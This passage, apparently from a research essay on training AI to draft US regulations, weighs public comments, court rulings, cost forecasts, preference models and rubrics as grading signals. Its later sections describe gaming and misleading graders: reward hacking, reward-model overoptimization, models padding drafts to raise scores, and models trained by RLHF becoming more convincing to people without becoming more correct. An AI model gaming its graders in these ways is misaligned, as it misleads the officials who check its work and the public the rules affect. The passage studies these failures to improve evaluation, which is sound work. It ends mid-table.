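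Even basic measurements of what changed depend on the method. *DOCKET* reports that 57 per cent of provisions survived in some form, while Leahey's *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule* gives a much lower figure in its title. Fan and Yao's method classed fewer than 2 per cent of duties as dropped. The studies cover different rules, but much of the difference probably comes from how closely two sentences must match to count as the same duty.

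Fan and Yao's program also compared sentences by overall similarity, and it was poor at telling editorial changes from substantive ones. It labelled 58 of 116 heavily discussed duties as merely edited, but after two people read them all, only 15 remained in that group. Such a program could easily class a change from 24 hours to 72 as editorial.

Developers could use the agency's written responses to improve the pairs. In *DOCKET*, agencies agreed with 25 per cent of the comments they answered, partly agreed with 11 per cent and disagreed with 35 per cent. When an agency agreed, the comment's wording reached the rule 74 per cent of the time, compared with 2.6 per cent when it disagreed. Developers could keep only the pairs where the agency admitted a specific error and a lawyer confirmed it. That would leave far fewer pairs, but a model trained on them would be more likely to learn what a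 correction looks like. Developers would first need to extend the dataset, which tracks duties but not the reasoning in preambles, where the engineer's correction belongs.

### Fake comments

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal net neutrality, the requirement that internet providers treat all traffic alike, and received more than 20 million comments. New York's attorney general reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake. Broadband companies funded a campaign that generated about 8.5 million fake comments in favour of repeal, and one college student generated about 7.7 million against it. A reward based on comment counts would mostly have measured which side sent more fakes.

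Form letters are fairly easy to remove. Spangher and colleagues grouped near-identical comments with a standard method that looks for shared runs of words. Language models make this harder because they can word the same objection in thousands of ways. *Don't Believe the Hype* (Skerry, 2026), citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that Southern California's air pollution authority received more than 20,000 AI-generated comments against a proposal to phase out gas appliances, then rejected the proposal. This does not prove that the comments decided the vote, but board members who looked at the number of messages would have been misled about public opinion.

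Repeated comments are less of a problem for a developer who collects distinct points, because 20,000 versions of one objection are still one point to check. The greater danger is a comment that cites an invented study, or a campaign that raises thousands of different false points and leaves staff to investigate each one.

### Sorting 100,000 comments

Agencies want AI to sort comments because large dockets take a long time to read. DOGE told housing officials that its deregulation tool, SweetREX, could cut the time needed to analyze and review more than 100,000 comments from about 36 hours to 2.4, according to FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD*. A former Labor Department employee called the assumptions "wildly incorrect" because the work often took weeks, even on rules that the department wanted to issue quickly.

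The arithmetic supports the former employee. One person reading 100,000 comments in 36 hours would spend 1.3 seconds on each. If 90 per cent were form letters that staff could set aside at once, the rest would get 13 seconds each. A computer could process the whole set in 2.4 hours, but if 1,000 of the comments raised significant points, one official reviewing all of those in the same time would have less than nine seconds for each.

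Models are good at telling whether a comment supports or opposes a rule, which is the easiest part of the job. Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Disagree*, gave four models 1,260 comments on a rule about which foods shops must stock to accept food stamps. On a sample that people had labelled, the models identified support or opposition correctly 93 to 96 per cent of the time. But when they had to name each comment's main argument, one model produced an average of 137 different themes and another 237. Different models' lists had almost no labels in common, partly because they used different words for similar ideas. An official might therefore see different issues depending on which model the agency used.

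Once the models had a fixed list of 17 categories, the deepest disagreements disappeared, but Najera and colleagues argue that the list only hid them. A comment with three arguments still gets only one label. In a smaller test, a human reader who saw all the models' labels and then reconsidered often wrote a description that no model had offered.

Summaries can also lose or distort unusual points. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on summarising public opinions and found that they tended to under-represent minority positions. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) describes an earlier test on comments to a federal agency, in which models often changed the meaning in subtle but significant ways. Newer models probably make fewer such errors, but a summary might still leave out a rare comment, such as one from a two-person utility.

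An agency could use past dockets to test whether the tool omits points, as Ascher suggests. It would run the tool on the original comments without showing it the agency's response document, then count how many of the points the agency had answered appear in the tool's summary. Recent dockets would be better for this, since a model may have seen older responses in training.

But the agency's responses are an imperfect answer key. In the net neutrality case, the FCC unusually cited individual comments by number, and an earlier researcher had recovered about 1,200 links between comments and responses. *DOCKET*'s matching system found 88 per cent of them, but it also found about nine times as many responses beyond those the FCC had cited. A tool could therefore lose marks for finding a real point that the agency had ignored.

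Reading a random sample of the comments a tool sets aside is also a weaker check than it sounds. Suppose the tool sets aside 100,000 comments, and staff read 300 of them without finding a significant one. The tool could still have missed about 1,000 significant comments, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Staff would have to read roughly 26,000 to be equally confident that it had missed fewer than about ten.

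Staff could test for rare omissions with less work by planting comments. They could write 50 comments that each contain one significant point, mix them into a copy of an old docket, and count how many the tool reports. Some should be short and badly spelled, and others should put the point on page 30 of an attachment. Another could repeat the wording of a form letter and add one new fact at the end, because a tool that groups near-identical comments may discard that fact.

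AI can also distort the agency's answers. In *Ticking the Boxes*, Aida imagines an agency that tells a model to "rebut and reject all critical comments". An employee given the same instruction might have doubts while writing, but a model would probably comply. The agency's disagreement would then be weak evidence that a comment was wrong, so engineers could no longer rely on the responses to choose good training pairs. The public may not know when this happens. In October 2025, a student advocacy group sued to find out how much the Education Department had used AI in its rulemaking, after the department appeared to have used it to review and answer comments.

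### Comments as a list of things to check

Comments are therefore more useful for finding specific errors than for scoring drafts. For each factual or legal point, staff could record the passage it concerns and, after checking, whether the commenter was right, wrong or making a policy argument. The policy arguments would go to the official. The confirmed errors would become test cases, and a later draft on the same subject would fail if it repeated one. For example, after the engineer's comment, a preamble would fail if it assumed that alarms reveal small leaks on older lines.

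Engineers could use the same records to test a drafting model on past rules. They would give it only the evidence the agency had before publishing its proposal, then check whether its draft avoids the mistakes that commenters later found. A draft could pass this test and still have other problems, because people who knew about them may never have commented.

A new draft has no comments yet, so a developer might ask models to simulate them. Spangher and colleagues tested this on 558 rulemakings, and only 18 to 30 per cent of the points that unprompted models raised matched a real commenter's point. Asking the models to speak for particular groups barely improved that share. The newest model tested was GPT-5, so current ones may do better.

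The models' comments also had a different slant from people's. About 60 per cent of GPT-5-mini's points were procedural, compared with 16 per cent of people's, and it opposed proposals outright far less often than people did. Safety accounted for three-quarters of the unions' points but only 6 per cent of the models'. Simulated comments could still help a drafter find an unclear procedure in the leak rule, but the agency should also ask a repair crew about it.

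## Can court decisions and later results supply the grade?

A lawsuit can test an agency's reasons harder than a comment can, because the agency has to defend them in front of a judge. In August 2026 Judge Christopher Cooper of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia temporarily blocked a teen pregnancy policy of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) summarised the ruling as finding that HHS had built the policy on citations that do not exist. The opinion, *Hennepin County, Minnesota v. United States Department of Health and Human Services* (2026), is more cautious about the citations and mostly concerns other faults.

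### The health department ruling

Since 2010 Congress has paid for programmes to reduce teen pregnancy. Three-quarters of the grant money must go to organisations that copy programmes "proven effective through rigorous evaluation". In June 2026 HHS published two notices inviting applications for new grants. Applicants would have to teach abstinence and "body literacy", a loosely defined idea about how a healthy body works, and avoid anything that might "normalize" sex among minors. The arbitrary-and-capricious test applied to the notices even though they were not regulations.

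Cooper held that the policy probably failed that test. HHS had not defined terms such as "normalize", so grantees had to guess what would make them lose their funding. It required body literacy while acknowledging a "near absence" of standards for teaching it. It also dropped much of its earlier approach without admitting the change. The ruling is a preliminary injunction, so Cooper decided only who was likely to win, on an incomplete record and with little argument from the government about the merits. On 1 September the case was still open and HHS had not appealed, according to Crosscheck.

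The citations take up one short passage in 61 pages. A lawyer for the plaintiffs looked up seven articles cited in the notices and could not find five of them as cited. Two appeared to be invented, and the other three had titles resembling those of articles in different journals. Cooper called such citations "a hallmark" of AI but did not find that anyone at HHS had used it. A routine lookup would have caught all five but would not have saved the policy, because "normalize" would still have been undefined.

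A developer who used only the outcome would get one label, "probably unlawful", for two long documents. The opinion is far more useful because it ties each fault to a passage. At the hearing, for example, the government's lawyer said that not all the programming had to cover abstinence or body literacy. Cooper thought such limits might be sensible but refused to count them, because the lawyer had proposed them in court and the agency had not put them in the notices. A reviewer could turn that into a check on any draft by listing the exceptions the agency would rely on in court and seeing whether each one is in the text.

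### Seven labels a year

A developer would need many outcomes to train a model on them. *Analyzing Major Rules in the Courts*, by Dimenstein, Goodson and Szeto, traces all 1,870 major rules (those with the largest economic effects) that agencies issued from 1996 to the end of the first Trump administration. Opponents challenged 397 of them, or 21 per cent, and 320 reached at least one judicial opinion. Of those 320, 49 per cent survived completely.

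The table spreads these figures evenly over 24 years. Its last row is based on the assumption that half the rulings depended on the quality of the agency's reasoning and the rest on its legal authority or some other point.

| Stage | Major rules per year |
|---|---|
| Issued | 78 |
| Challenged in court | 17 |
| Decided in at least one opinion | 13 |
| Decided on the agency's reasoning (assumed) | 7 |

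Yin and colleagues used 5,000 prompts to train each copy of one small model. At seven labels a year, collecting 5,000 would take about 700 years. Agencies also issue thousands of smaller rules. If those produced nine times as many usable rulings as the major rules do, collecting 5,000 labels would still take about 70 years.

Courts often reach mixed results, striking down one provision of a rule and leaving the others, or sending a rule back for a better explanation while keeping it in force. EPA rules survived completely in only 36 per cent of the decided cases, but the EPA's success rate rises to just over 62 per cent if some of the mixed results count as wins. Before training began, a developer would have to decide which mixed results to label as wins.

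Rulings also arrive late, and the model that wrote a draft will probably be obsolete by the time a court grades it. Cooper ruled five weeks after the plaintiffs sued, but a final judgment takes much longer. *Loper Bright*, decided in 2024, concerned a fishing rule issued more than four years earlier. In the Biden administration's fourth year, the Institute for Policy Integrity's *Biden Rules Through 2023* (2024) counted challenges to the administration's rules, and most were still undecided.

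### Which rules reach a judge

The rules that courts decide are not a random sample of the rules that agencies write. George Priest and Benjamin Klein set out the general reason in a 1984 paper on how disputes come to be litigated. In simplified form, two sides go to court rather than settle when

(p − q) × J > C

where p is the challenger's estimate of its own chance of winning, q is the other side's estimate of the same chance, J is the amount at stake and C is what both would save by settling. If both put the challenger's chance at 90 per cent, the left side is zero and they have no reason to fight. The cases that reach judgment are therefore mostly close ones, about which informed people disagree. If the two sides also have equal amounts at stake, the win rate tends towards 50 per cent, however good or bad the undecided cases were.

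The overall rate of 49 per cent is probably a coincidence rather than a confirmation. Complete survival ranged from 63 per cent for the Clinton administration's rules to 31 per cent for the first Trump administration's, and the Federal Communications Commission won almost three-quarters of its cases. Agencies can't settle as freely as companies do, because changing a final rule usually means another round of notice and comment. They also have more at stake than the current case, because a bad precedent will affect their later rules.

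Judges see few rules that are plainly sound or plainly hopeless, because an agency that expects to lose in court can repair a draft before issuing it, and a company that expects to lose can decide not to sue. A model early in training would produce many hopeless drafts, and past rulings would give a developer little help in grading them.

Rules also go unchallenged when suing would cost more than complying. PHMSA estimated that complying with its entire 2017 pipeline package would cost only $0.6 million a year. If one operator's share were $5,000 a year and a lawsuit cost $500,000 (both figures are invented), suing would not be worthwhile even if the operator were certain to win. Habit also affects which rules reach court, since some industries routinely sue their regulators and others have rarely done so for decades.

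A developer might work around the shortage of rulings by counting every rule that no court struck down as a success. On Dimenstein and colleagues' figures, about 163 of the 1,870 major rules lost at least in part, so 91 per cent would count as successes. Most of the remaining variation would reflect the rules' subjects. Opponents challenged 76 per cent of the EPA's major rules and 18 per cent of HHS's. Even if HHS had lost every challenge, 82 per cent of its rules would have survived. If every challenge to the EPA's rules had reached a decision and the agency had won at its usual rate, about 51 per cent of its rules would have survived. A model could raise its score by learning that rules about hospital payments are more likely to survive than rules about smoke, but that would not help someone who has to write a rule about smoke.

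### Different judges, different law

The label can also depend on who decides the case. In *The Real World of Arbitrariness Review* (2008), Thomas Miles and Cass Sunstein examined federal appeals judges' votes on whether decisions by the EPA and the National Labor Relations Board were arbitrary. They reported that Republican appointees were much more likely to strike down liberal decisions than conservative ones, and that Democratic appointees did the reverse. The pattern was stronger when presidents of the same party had appointed all the judges on a panel.

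Judges' politics can affect their rulings even if Republican and Democratic appointees uphold major rules equally often, as Dimenstein and colleagues found. Suppose each group upholds 70 per cent of the rules it favours and 40 per cent of the others. If each group sees an equal number of both kinds, each upholds 55 per cent overall, and the averages hide the effect of politics. To detect it, a developer would need to know each rule's political direction as well as each judge's party.

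Challengers know that judges differ, and they choose courts accordingly, so the same text could get a different label depending on where it is challenged. More than half the challenges to the Clinton administration's major rules began in the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, compared with only 12 per cent of challenges to the first Trump administration's major rules. Almost 40 per cent of challenges to the Biden administration's rules began in the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, or in one of its district courts.

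Changes in the law make old labels wrong even if the judges decided correctly at the time. For 40 years, until *Loper Bright*, the *Chevron* doctrine required courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute even if they would have read it differently. Many rules survived on that basis. The Supreme Court left the earlier decisions standing, so those rules did not automatically become unlawful. But courts no longer defer to an agency that issues a new rule based on an equally bold reading. A model trained on the agencies' old wins would learn to stretch statutes further than courts now allow.

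The duty to give reasons could also change, in the opposite direction. In *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making*, the administrative law scholar Pierce explains that the Administrative Procedure Act requires only a "concise general statement" of a rule's basis and purpose. Courts built the much heavier modern duty on that phrase and the ban on arbitrary action. In 1935, the Supreme Court upheld a regulation because the agency's lawyer could suggest a plausible justification for it, even though there were no findings and no evidence in the record. Pierce thinks a Court committed to the literal text of statutes could make a good case for returning to something like that standard, but hopes it won't. Recent decisions suggest it won't, including a unanimous one in 2025 that relied on the duty to explain a change of position. If the Court did relax the standard, many rules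 that lost in court because of weak explanations should now win.

Even the effect of losing in court may change. When a court vacates a rule, the rule usually no longer applies to anyone. The Trump administration has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether judges have that power, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Urges High Court To Curb APA Rule Vacatur*. If judges don't have it, a rule could be unlawful for the company that sued and still bind its competitors.

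### What a model would learn from surviving lawsuits

Suppose a developer solved all these problems and could accurately reward a model for every draft that survives in court. The best evidence on what the model would learn comes from *Regulatory Impact Analysis and Litigation Risk* (Carrigan, Ellig and Xie, 2024), which followed 126 economically significant rules from 2008 to 2013. Courts overturned 23 of them at least in part. The paper compared those outcomes with the quality of each rule's economic analysis, as scored by the Mercatus Center's Report Card, and with whether the agency had explained how it used the analysis.

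A better analysis went with a lower risk of losing in court only where the agency had explained how the analysis affected its decisions; otherwise, quality made no difference. Explaining the use of a poor analysis went with a higher risk, perhaps because it led the court to examine the analysis. With only 23 losses, the estimates are uncertain, and agencies that explained themselves may have differed in other ways. But if the pattern is real, a model with a weak analysis could raise the rule's chance of surviving in court either by improving the analysis, which takes evidence the model may not have, or by leaving out how the agency used it.

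A survival reward would also favour long preambles. A court can strike down a rule because the agency left a significant comment unanswered, but no court will strike one down because the agency answered too many. Jones and Ünel, in *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?*, describe agencies already writing final rules to be "litigation-proof". Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, argues that accumulated procedural requirements have made government harder to understand and less effective. People get tired of writing defensive paragraphs, but a model could add 200 pages of them to the leak rule in a few minutes. The two-person utility would still have to find the instructions on whom to telephone.

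The rule itself would probably become weaker. This version of the invented leak rule would be very hard to challenge:

> An operator should consider reporting a significant leak as soon as the operator judges it practicable.

To sue in federal court, a person needs standing, which means showing a concrete injury that the rule caused and the court could remedy. The sentence requires nothing of operators, so they have no injury. A family living beside a pipeline would have to show that this wording, rather than the pipeline or its operator, put them at risk. The sentence might stay in the Code for decades without a lawsuit or a useful report.

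Courts sometimes strike down weak rules too, though. Carrigan and colleagues cite a study of appeals court cases about agencies' economic analysis in which judges struck down some part of the decision. In 56 percent of those cases, the court's reasoning suggested that the agency had regulated too little, and in 44 percent that it had regulated too much. The *State Farm* case arose because an agency had withdrawn a rule requiring airbags or automatic seatbelts, and insurers could afford to sue. So a survival reward would push only some rules towards weakness, those where the people who stand to lose from a weak rule are scattered, poor or unaware of it.

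### Waiting for results

Courts don't assess whether a rule worked. To find that out, someone has to measure the results after the rule takes effect, which economists call retrospective review. US agencies have some duty to do this. A 1980 statute requires them to re-examine, within ten years, rules that significantly affect many small businesses, and in 2011 President Obama ordered agencies to plan wider reviews. But an agency can conclude that a rule is still needed without measuring its effects.

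Costs are the easiest result to compare with a forecast, because a rule's preamble usually includes a cost estimate. In *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (2000), Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson compared estimated and actual costs for 28 rules, mostly on the environment and workplace safety. Agencies had overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated that of only three.

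Total costs came in below agencies' forecasts largely because the rules achieved less than expected, for instance because some firms did not comply. Harrington and his co-writers also checked the cost per unit, such as per ton of pollution removed. For ordinary EPA and workplace safety rules, those estimates were often accurate, and the errors went in both directions. If half the operators ignored the leak rule, it would cost about half as much as forecast, and an AI rewarded for low costs would be rewarded for that failure.

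Later work supports the caution. In 2006 Harrington studied more rules and found that agencies tended to overestimate benefits as well as costs, with no clear bias in the ratio between them. In 2014 EPA economists led by Elizabeth Kopits did detailed case studies of a few rules. Several suggested that the agency had overestimated costs, but the economists had trouble getting reliable figures for what firms had spent. Reviewers also tend to study rules that happen to have records, so these samples have a selection problem too.

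Benefits are harder to measure because nobody can observe what would have happened without the rule. Suppose operators report 300 leaks in the year before the rule takes effect and 400 in the year after. The increase could mean that the pipes got worse, but it could equally mean that the rule is working, since a reporting rule is supposed to produce more reports.

A comparison group helps. Suppose the average delay before operators report a leak falls from 30 hours to 12. At small utilities, which the rule exempts, it falls from 30 hours to 20 over the same period, perhaps because everyone has bought better sensors. The estimated effect of the rule is the difference between the two changes:

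(30 − 12) − (30 − 20) = 8 hours

rather than the 18 hours that a simple before-and-after comparison gives. The estimate depends on the assumption that the larger operators would have improved by the same ten hours without the rule. If they were already buying sensors faster than the small utilities, the rule did less than it seems. Many rules apply to everyone at once and leave no comparison group at all.

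Faster reporting matters mainly because it might prevent deaths and injuries, and these are rare enough for chance to hide the effect. Suppose there are 20 serious accidents a year and the rule prevents two. If accidents occur independently, chance alone will typically move the yearly count by four or five. An analyst would need about 37 years of data before the rule and 37 after it for a difference of two a year to be statistically significant at the usual threshold. The pipes, the sensors and probably the rule would change in that time.

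The wait is shorter for an outcome like reporting delay, but it is still six years from draft to result: two to finish the rule, one for operators to comply and three to collect data. The result would also reflect much more than the draft, because it depends on how many inspectors the agency employs and whether the telephone number for reports works. Two wordings of the same rule can't both be in force for the same operators, so the results can't be used to compare the adopted wording with the one the agency rejected.

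Forecasts could provide a faster and fairer signal. A developer could ask a model to predict the compliance cost of past rules from the evidence available at the time, then score the predictions against the actual costs. A few dozen well-measured rules would work better as a test than as training data. The scores would also measure forecasting rather than drafting, since a model can correctly predict that a bad rule will cost $2 million a year.

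### Whether a model's reasons count

Courts may also have to decide whether reasons written by a model count as the agency's own. Former federal officials have warned that courts may overturn actions that agencies take with AI's help, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists.

The argument against relying on a model starts from the statute, which lets an agency act only after "consideration" of the material before it. Ascher and Lewis, in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, read the case law as plausibly requiring people to do some of that considering. An official who approves a model's choice and justification without real thought has not deliberated, however good the text is. They point to DOGE's deregulation plan, which gave a person 12 minutes to review each AI-written proposal. Courts also reject "contrived" reasons, which an agency makes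 up to support a decision it took on other grounds. A model told to justify a decision can easily produce such reasons.

Ascher and Lewis add a narrower point that may be easier to prove in court. When an agency bases a rule on a mathematical model, judges expect it to explain the model's assumptions and defend its methods. By analogy, an agency that relies on a language model should have to explain how it chose and instructed the model, how it checked the output and why it trusts the results.

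Jones and Ünel expect courts to care mainly about the final document. Nothing in the Administrative Procedure Act forbids computational tools, and agencies already pay contractors to read and summarise comments. If the agency bases the rule on evidence, answers the significant comments and explains its reasoning coherently, they think a judge is unlikely to ask how AI was involved unless something else arouses suspicion. Judges already review rules without knowing how much of the preamble the signing official read. Older law also supports Jones and Ünel, since courts have long refused to question officials about how they reached a decision unless there is strong evidence of bad faith.

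The two sides disagree mainly about whether the duty concerns the document or the thinking behind it, and less about what a good preamble contains. Jones and Ünel's prediction is probably right for most cases, because a judge usually sees only the agency's record. But a case from May 2026 shows how suspicion can arise. In 2025, DOGE staff ended more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities, worth over $100 million. CBS News reported that the staff acknowledged they had not looked at the applications and had used ChatGPT to help come up with reasons. The court had their emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony. The Authors Guild, one of the plaintiffs, quotes the opinion as describing an "utter lack of reasoning" behind many of ChatGPT's rationales.

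Judge McMahon (2026) ruled for the plaintiffs in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* because the terminations violated free speech and equal protection and because DOGE had no authority to make them. The judgment did not rest on the claim that the decisions were arbitrary and capricious. A developer who labelled ChatGPT's rationales "unlawful" because the plaintiffs won would therefore be misstating what the court held. The case also concerned grants rather than regulations, as the HHS case did.

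Orbea and Froude, in *Determining the Reasonableness of Regulating with AI*, suggest that judges should look harder at an agency's use of AI where Congress left the agency more discretion, where a model did substantive drafting or analysis, and where safety or individual rights are at stake. Safety is always at stake in the leak rule, but the agency's discretion varies. Congress has already made the main choice about the one-hour limit for reporting serious accidents, so a model that drafts that paragraph decides little. For smaller leaks, the agency has to choose whether to require reports at all and how soon they are due. A court following this approach would want to know whether a person made those choices.

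In *AI, Taxi Drivers, and Administrative Law*, Coglianese would let agencies rely on a model if they can show that it works. Coglianese also argues that if tests proved a tool did a task better than people, refusing to use it would almost certainly be arbitrary. Tests could show this for a repeated task such as sorting comments. But ChatGPT will also confidently recommend that the EPA cut its limit for ozone in the air from 70 parts per billion to 60. The EPA sets one national standard per pollutant, so nobody can check how often such answers are right. To defend the lower limit, the agency would still have to compare the alternatives and predict their effects.

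The lack of an agreed score therefore matters in court as well as in training, because an agency can't cite a model's record of good policy choices if nobody can grade those choices. Jones and Ünel suggest a more modest role for the model, which would set out several options with their advantages and drawbacks and leave the agency to pick one. For smaller leaks, the official could choose between one hour, 24 hours and 72 hours, and write a page explaining the choice before the model drafts anything. The preamble would then explain a human decision, and a reviewer could check the preamble against that page.

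## What does a model learn when the grades are only partly right?

Citation checks, lawyers' marks, commenters' corrections and court rulings are each right about some drafts and wrong about others. If a grader makes the same mistake every time, the model learns to write drafts that reflect that mistake. How much harm this does depends on the training method and the kind of mistake.

### Copying past rules

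Imitation uses no grades, so a model trained on past rules mostly picks up whatever is common in them. If nine in ten past reporting rules gave companies 24 hours, the model would tend to write 24 hours, whether the subject was a gas leak or a late form. It would also copy passages that were right when written but are now out of date, such as an analysis required by an executive order that a later president revoked.

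Engineers can also reward a model for memorising the law. *LegalOne* (2026), which describes a family of legal models, includes an exercise in which the model completes a provision given only the statute's name or the article number. That should make the model less likely to invent law. But laws change, so a drafting model still needs to look up the current text.

### Learning what reviewers prefer

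A preference model learns from people's choices between pairs of drafts but not from their reasons, so it picks up anything the chosen drafts have in common. If an agency's best lawyers happen to write long preambles, the model will learn to reward length. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, name length, formatting quirks and the annotators' own biases as the features such models usually learn by mistake. A model trained on pairs of proposed and final rules would also learn the political concessions made between the two.

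*LexReward* (Cai, Dai and colleagues, 2026) builds reward models for Chinese legal text and splits quality into style, legal content and reasoning. The style score measures how closely a text resembles real court documents in five respects, including sentence length, stock phrases and emotive words. This is a reasonable way to teach a model to sound like a court. A US version for regulations would teach it to sound like the Federal Register, and a rule could lose points for being unusual if it told a utility with two employees, in plain words, whom to call.

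Keeping the three scores separate made the grading of style more accurate. The separate style model was right 81.75 per cent of the time on a test where guessing would score 50. When Cai and colleagues merged the three models into one, accuracy on style fell to 69.75 per cent, while accuracy on legal content barely changed. One general-purpose reward model did slightly better on legal content than their specialised one, so training a grader on legal text doesn't guarantee better legal judgement.

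### Picking the best of 16 drafts

Suppose a model writes 16 drafts of the leak rule and the agency keeps the one with the highest score. Each score is the draft's true quality plus an error that has nothing to do with quality. Both follow a normal distribution, quality with a standard deviation of 1 and error with a standard deviation of 2. The standard deviation of the scores is then

√(1² + 2²) = 2.236

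The best of 16 draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.766 standard deviations above the mean. The winning draft therefore beats the average score by

1.766 × 2.236 ≈ 3.9 points

Quality accounts for 1² / (1² + 2²), or one-fifth, of the variation in scores, so on average it accounts for the same share of the winner's lead. With 16 drafts, the winner scores about 4 points above the average draft, but only about 0.8 points of that lead are quality and the other 3.2 are luck. Writing 1,000 drafts would raise the lead to 7.2 points, of which only 1.4 would be quality.

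This is wasteful, but the agency still gets a better draft. If engineers train a drafting model on the winners, the luck in their scores mostly disappears, because the model can't learn to reproduce a grader's random errors. Averaging scores from five graders with independent errors would raise the gain in quality from 0.8 to 1.3.

Now suppose the error comes from padding. The grader marks each draft's substance correctly, then adds two points for each unit of padding, where a unit is one standard deviation. The scores have the same spread as before, and the winner still scores 3.9 points above average. It has 0.8 points more substance than the average draft, but also 1.6 units more padding. If each unit makes a draft half a point worse by wasting the reader's time and burying instructions, the winner is no better than the average draft. If each unit makes it a full point worse, the winner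 is 0.8 points worse than average.

A model can also learn to pad its drafts, whereas it can't learn to be lucky, so the next 16 drafts will start out longer. Using five graders won't help if they all favor long preambles. The available evidence limits how much substance a draft can have, but a model can always add another paragraph saying that the agency considered the matter carefully.

Polish can also raise a draft's grade. A smooth explanation of a 24-hour deadline may get a higher grade than an awkward one in which the agency admits it has no data on small leaks.

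### When the score rises and the drafts get worse

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect over the course of training. Paying people to grade every stage would have been expensive, so they treated one reward model's scores as the true scores. They trained other reward models to predict those scores, then optimised language models to raise the predicted scores. Past a certain point, the predicted score kept rising while the true score fell. This happened both when they picked the answer with the highest predicted score from many and when they used reinforcement learning.

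For reinforcement learning, the true score followed the formula

R(d) = d × (α − β × log d)

where d is a measure of how far the model has moved from its starting point, and α and β are constants that depend on things such as the size of the reward model. The score rises, peaks and falls. On this formula, a model that has moved about 2.7 times as far as the peak has lost everything it gained.

An agency would want to know how many graded drafts it needs to delay the drop in quality. Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for this, and four years later *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) was still an attempt to find one.

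The problem remains when engineers leave out the reward model and train a drafting model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected drafts, a method Cai and colleagues also used. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fitted this kind of training when GPT-4's choices were used as the measure of true quality. Correcting for length did not stop the decline and may have made it worse. A developer who noticed preambles getting longer could therefore penalise length and still end up with worse preambles.

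Human graders can be exploited too. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues trained models on an imperfect reward and found that the models became better at convincing people without becoming more correct. For comparison, they trained models on a perfect reward, given only for correct answers or programs that passed every test. Correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the question-answering task, the explanations were often unconvincing because the models hadn't been rewarded for explaining well, and people marked themselves as unsure.

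An agency can't use its lawyers' approval rate to tell whether training has worked. The rate might rise because the drafts are better or only because they are more persuasive, and it might not rise even if the model makes fewer legal errors. For a clearer answer, someone could plant the same 20 legal mistakes in drafts from the old model and the new one, and count how many the lawyers find in each set. If they find 15 in the old model's drafts and nine in the new model's, the new model's prose makes mistakes harder to see.

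### Rubrics as rewards

Since 2025 much of the work on tasks without a checkable answer has used rubrics as the reward. Gunjal and colleagues used them for about 20,000 medical questions and a similar number of science questions. For each question, a strong model read a reference answer and wrote a rubric of 7 to 20 items, each labelled essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The small model being trained wrote 16 answers. An AI grader scored them against the rubric, and training favoured the higher-scoring ones.

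In one version, the grader checked each rubric item separately, and the reward was the weighted share of items the answer satisfied. In another, which worked better, the grader read the whole rubric and gave a single mark. Compared with training on an AI grader's plain mark out of ten, training with rubrics raised scores by up to 31 per cent on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, and by up to 7 per cent on a multiple-choice science test.

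A further experiment on HealthBench compared ways of training the same small model:

| What the model learned from | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| An AI grader's mark out of ten | 23.9% |
| An AI grader's comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| An AI-written rubric, with no reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| An AI-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

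A new regulation has no reference answer, so the fourth row is the closest match. It is still eight points above the plain mark, which suggests that writing down the criteria helps even without a model answer. Gunjal and colleagues also found that using one generic rubric for every question did worse than writing a rubric for each. A standard checklist of good drafting practice may therefore add little unless someone extends it for each regulation.

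Depending on its weights, a rubric can give a lawful draft and an unlawful one the same score. Suppose the leak rule's rubric has three items: staying within the one-hour cap (weight 1.0), defining "discovery" (0.7) and naming the office to call (0.3). A lawful draft that passes only the first item gets half the available weight, as does an unlawful draft that passes only the other two. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) sorts rubric items for legal practice questions into core requirements, optional extras, errors that should reduce the score and conditions that decide whether another item applies. An agency could label its own items in a similar way and withhold all credit for extras until a draft passes the core legal items.

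*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) replaces fixed weights with a statistical model like those used for school exams, which gives more weight to rubric items that separate good answers from bad ones. The method beat ordinary training by 1.7 points across four sets of questions. But it assumes that all the items measure one underlying quality. The pipeline inspector and the utility adviser would mark some items in opposite directions, so a single scale would hide their disagreement.

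### What the rubrics left out

In the main experiments, the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, graded answers both during training and in the HealthBench test. Gunjal and several colleagues later joined Mahmoud, Rezaei and others to check what happens with better graders, in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained models on medical and science rubrics, once with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and once with a stronger model. Three leading models from different companies, none of which were used in training, then graded the results against the same rubrics.

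At regular intervals, Mahmoud and colleagues checked the rubric items that the training grader had newly credited and measured the share that all three outside judges rejected. On medical questions, the share of these false gains rose from 39 to 65 per cent with the weak grader and stayed between 15 and 21 per cent with the strong one. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, but the decline did not show in its training score.

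They sorted more than 53,000 false credits into three kinds of mistake. The examples in the last two columns are invented.

| The grader's mistake | Share | Item in a leak-rule rubric | Draft that wrongly gets the credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a requirement | 36% | Names the office and gives its number | Names the office only |
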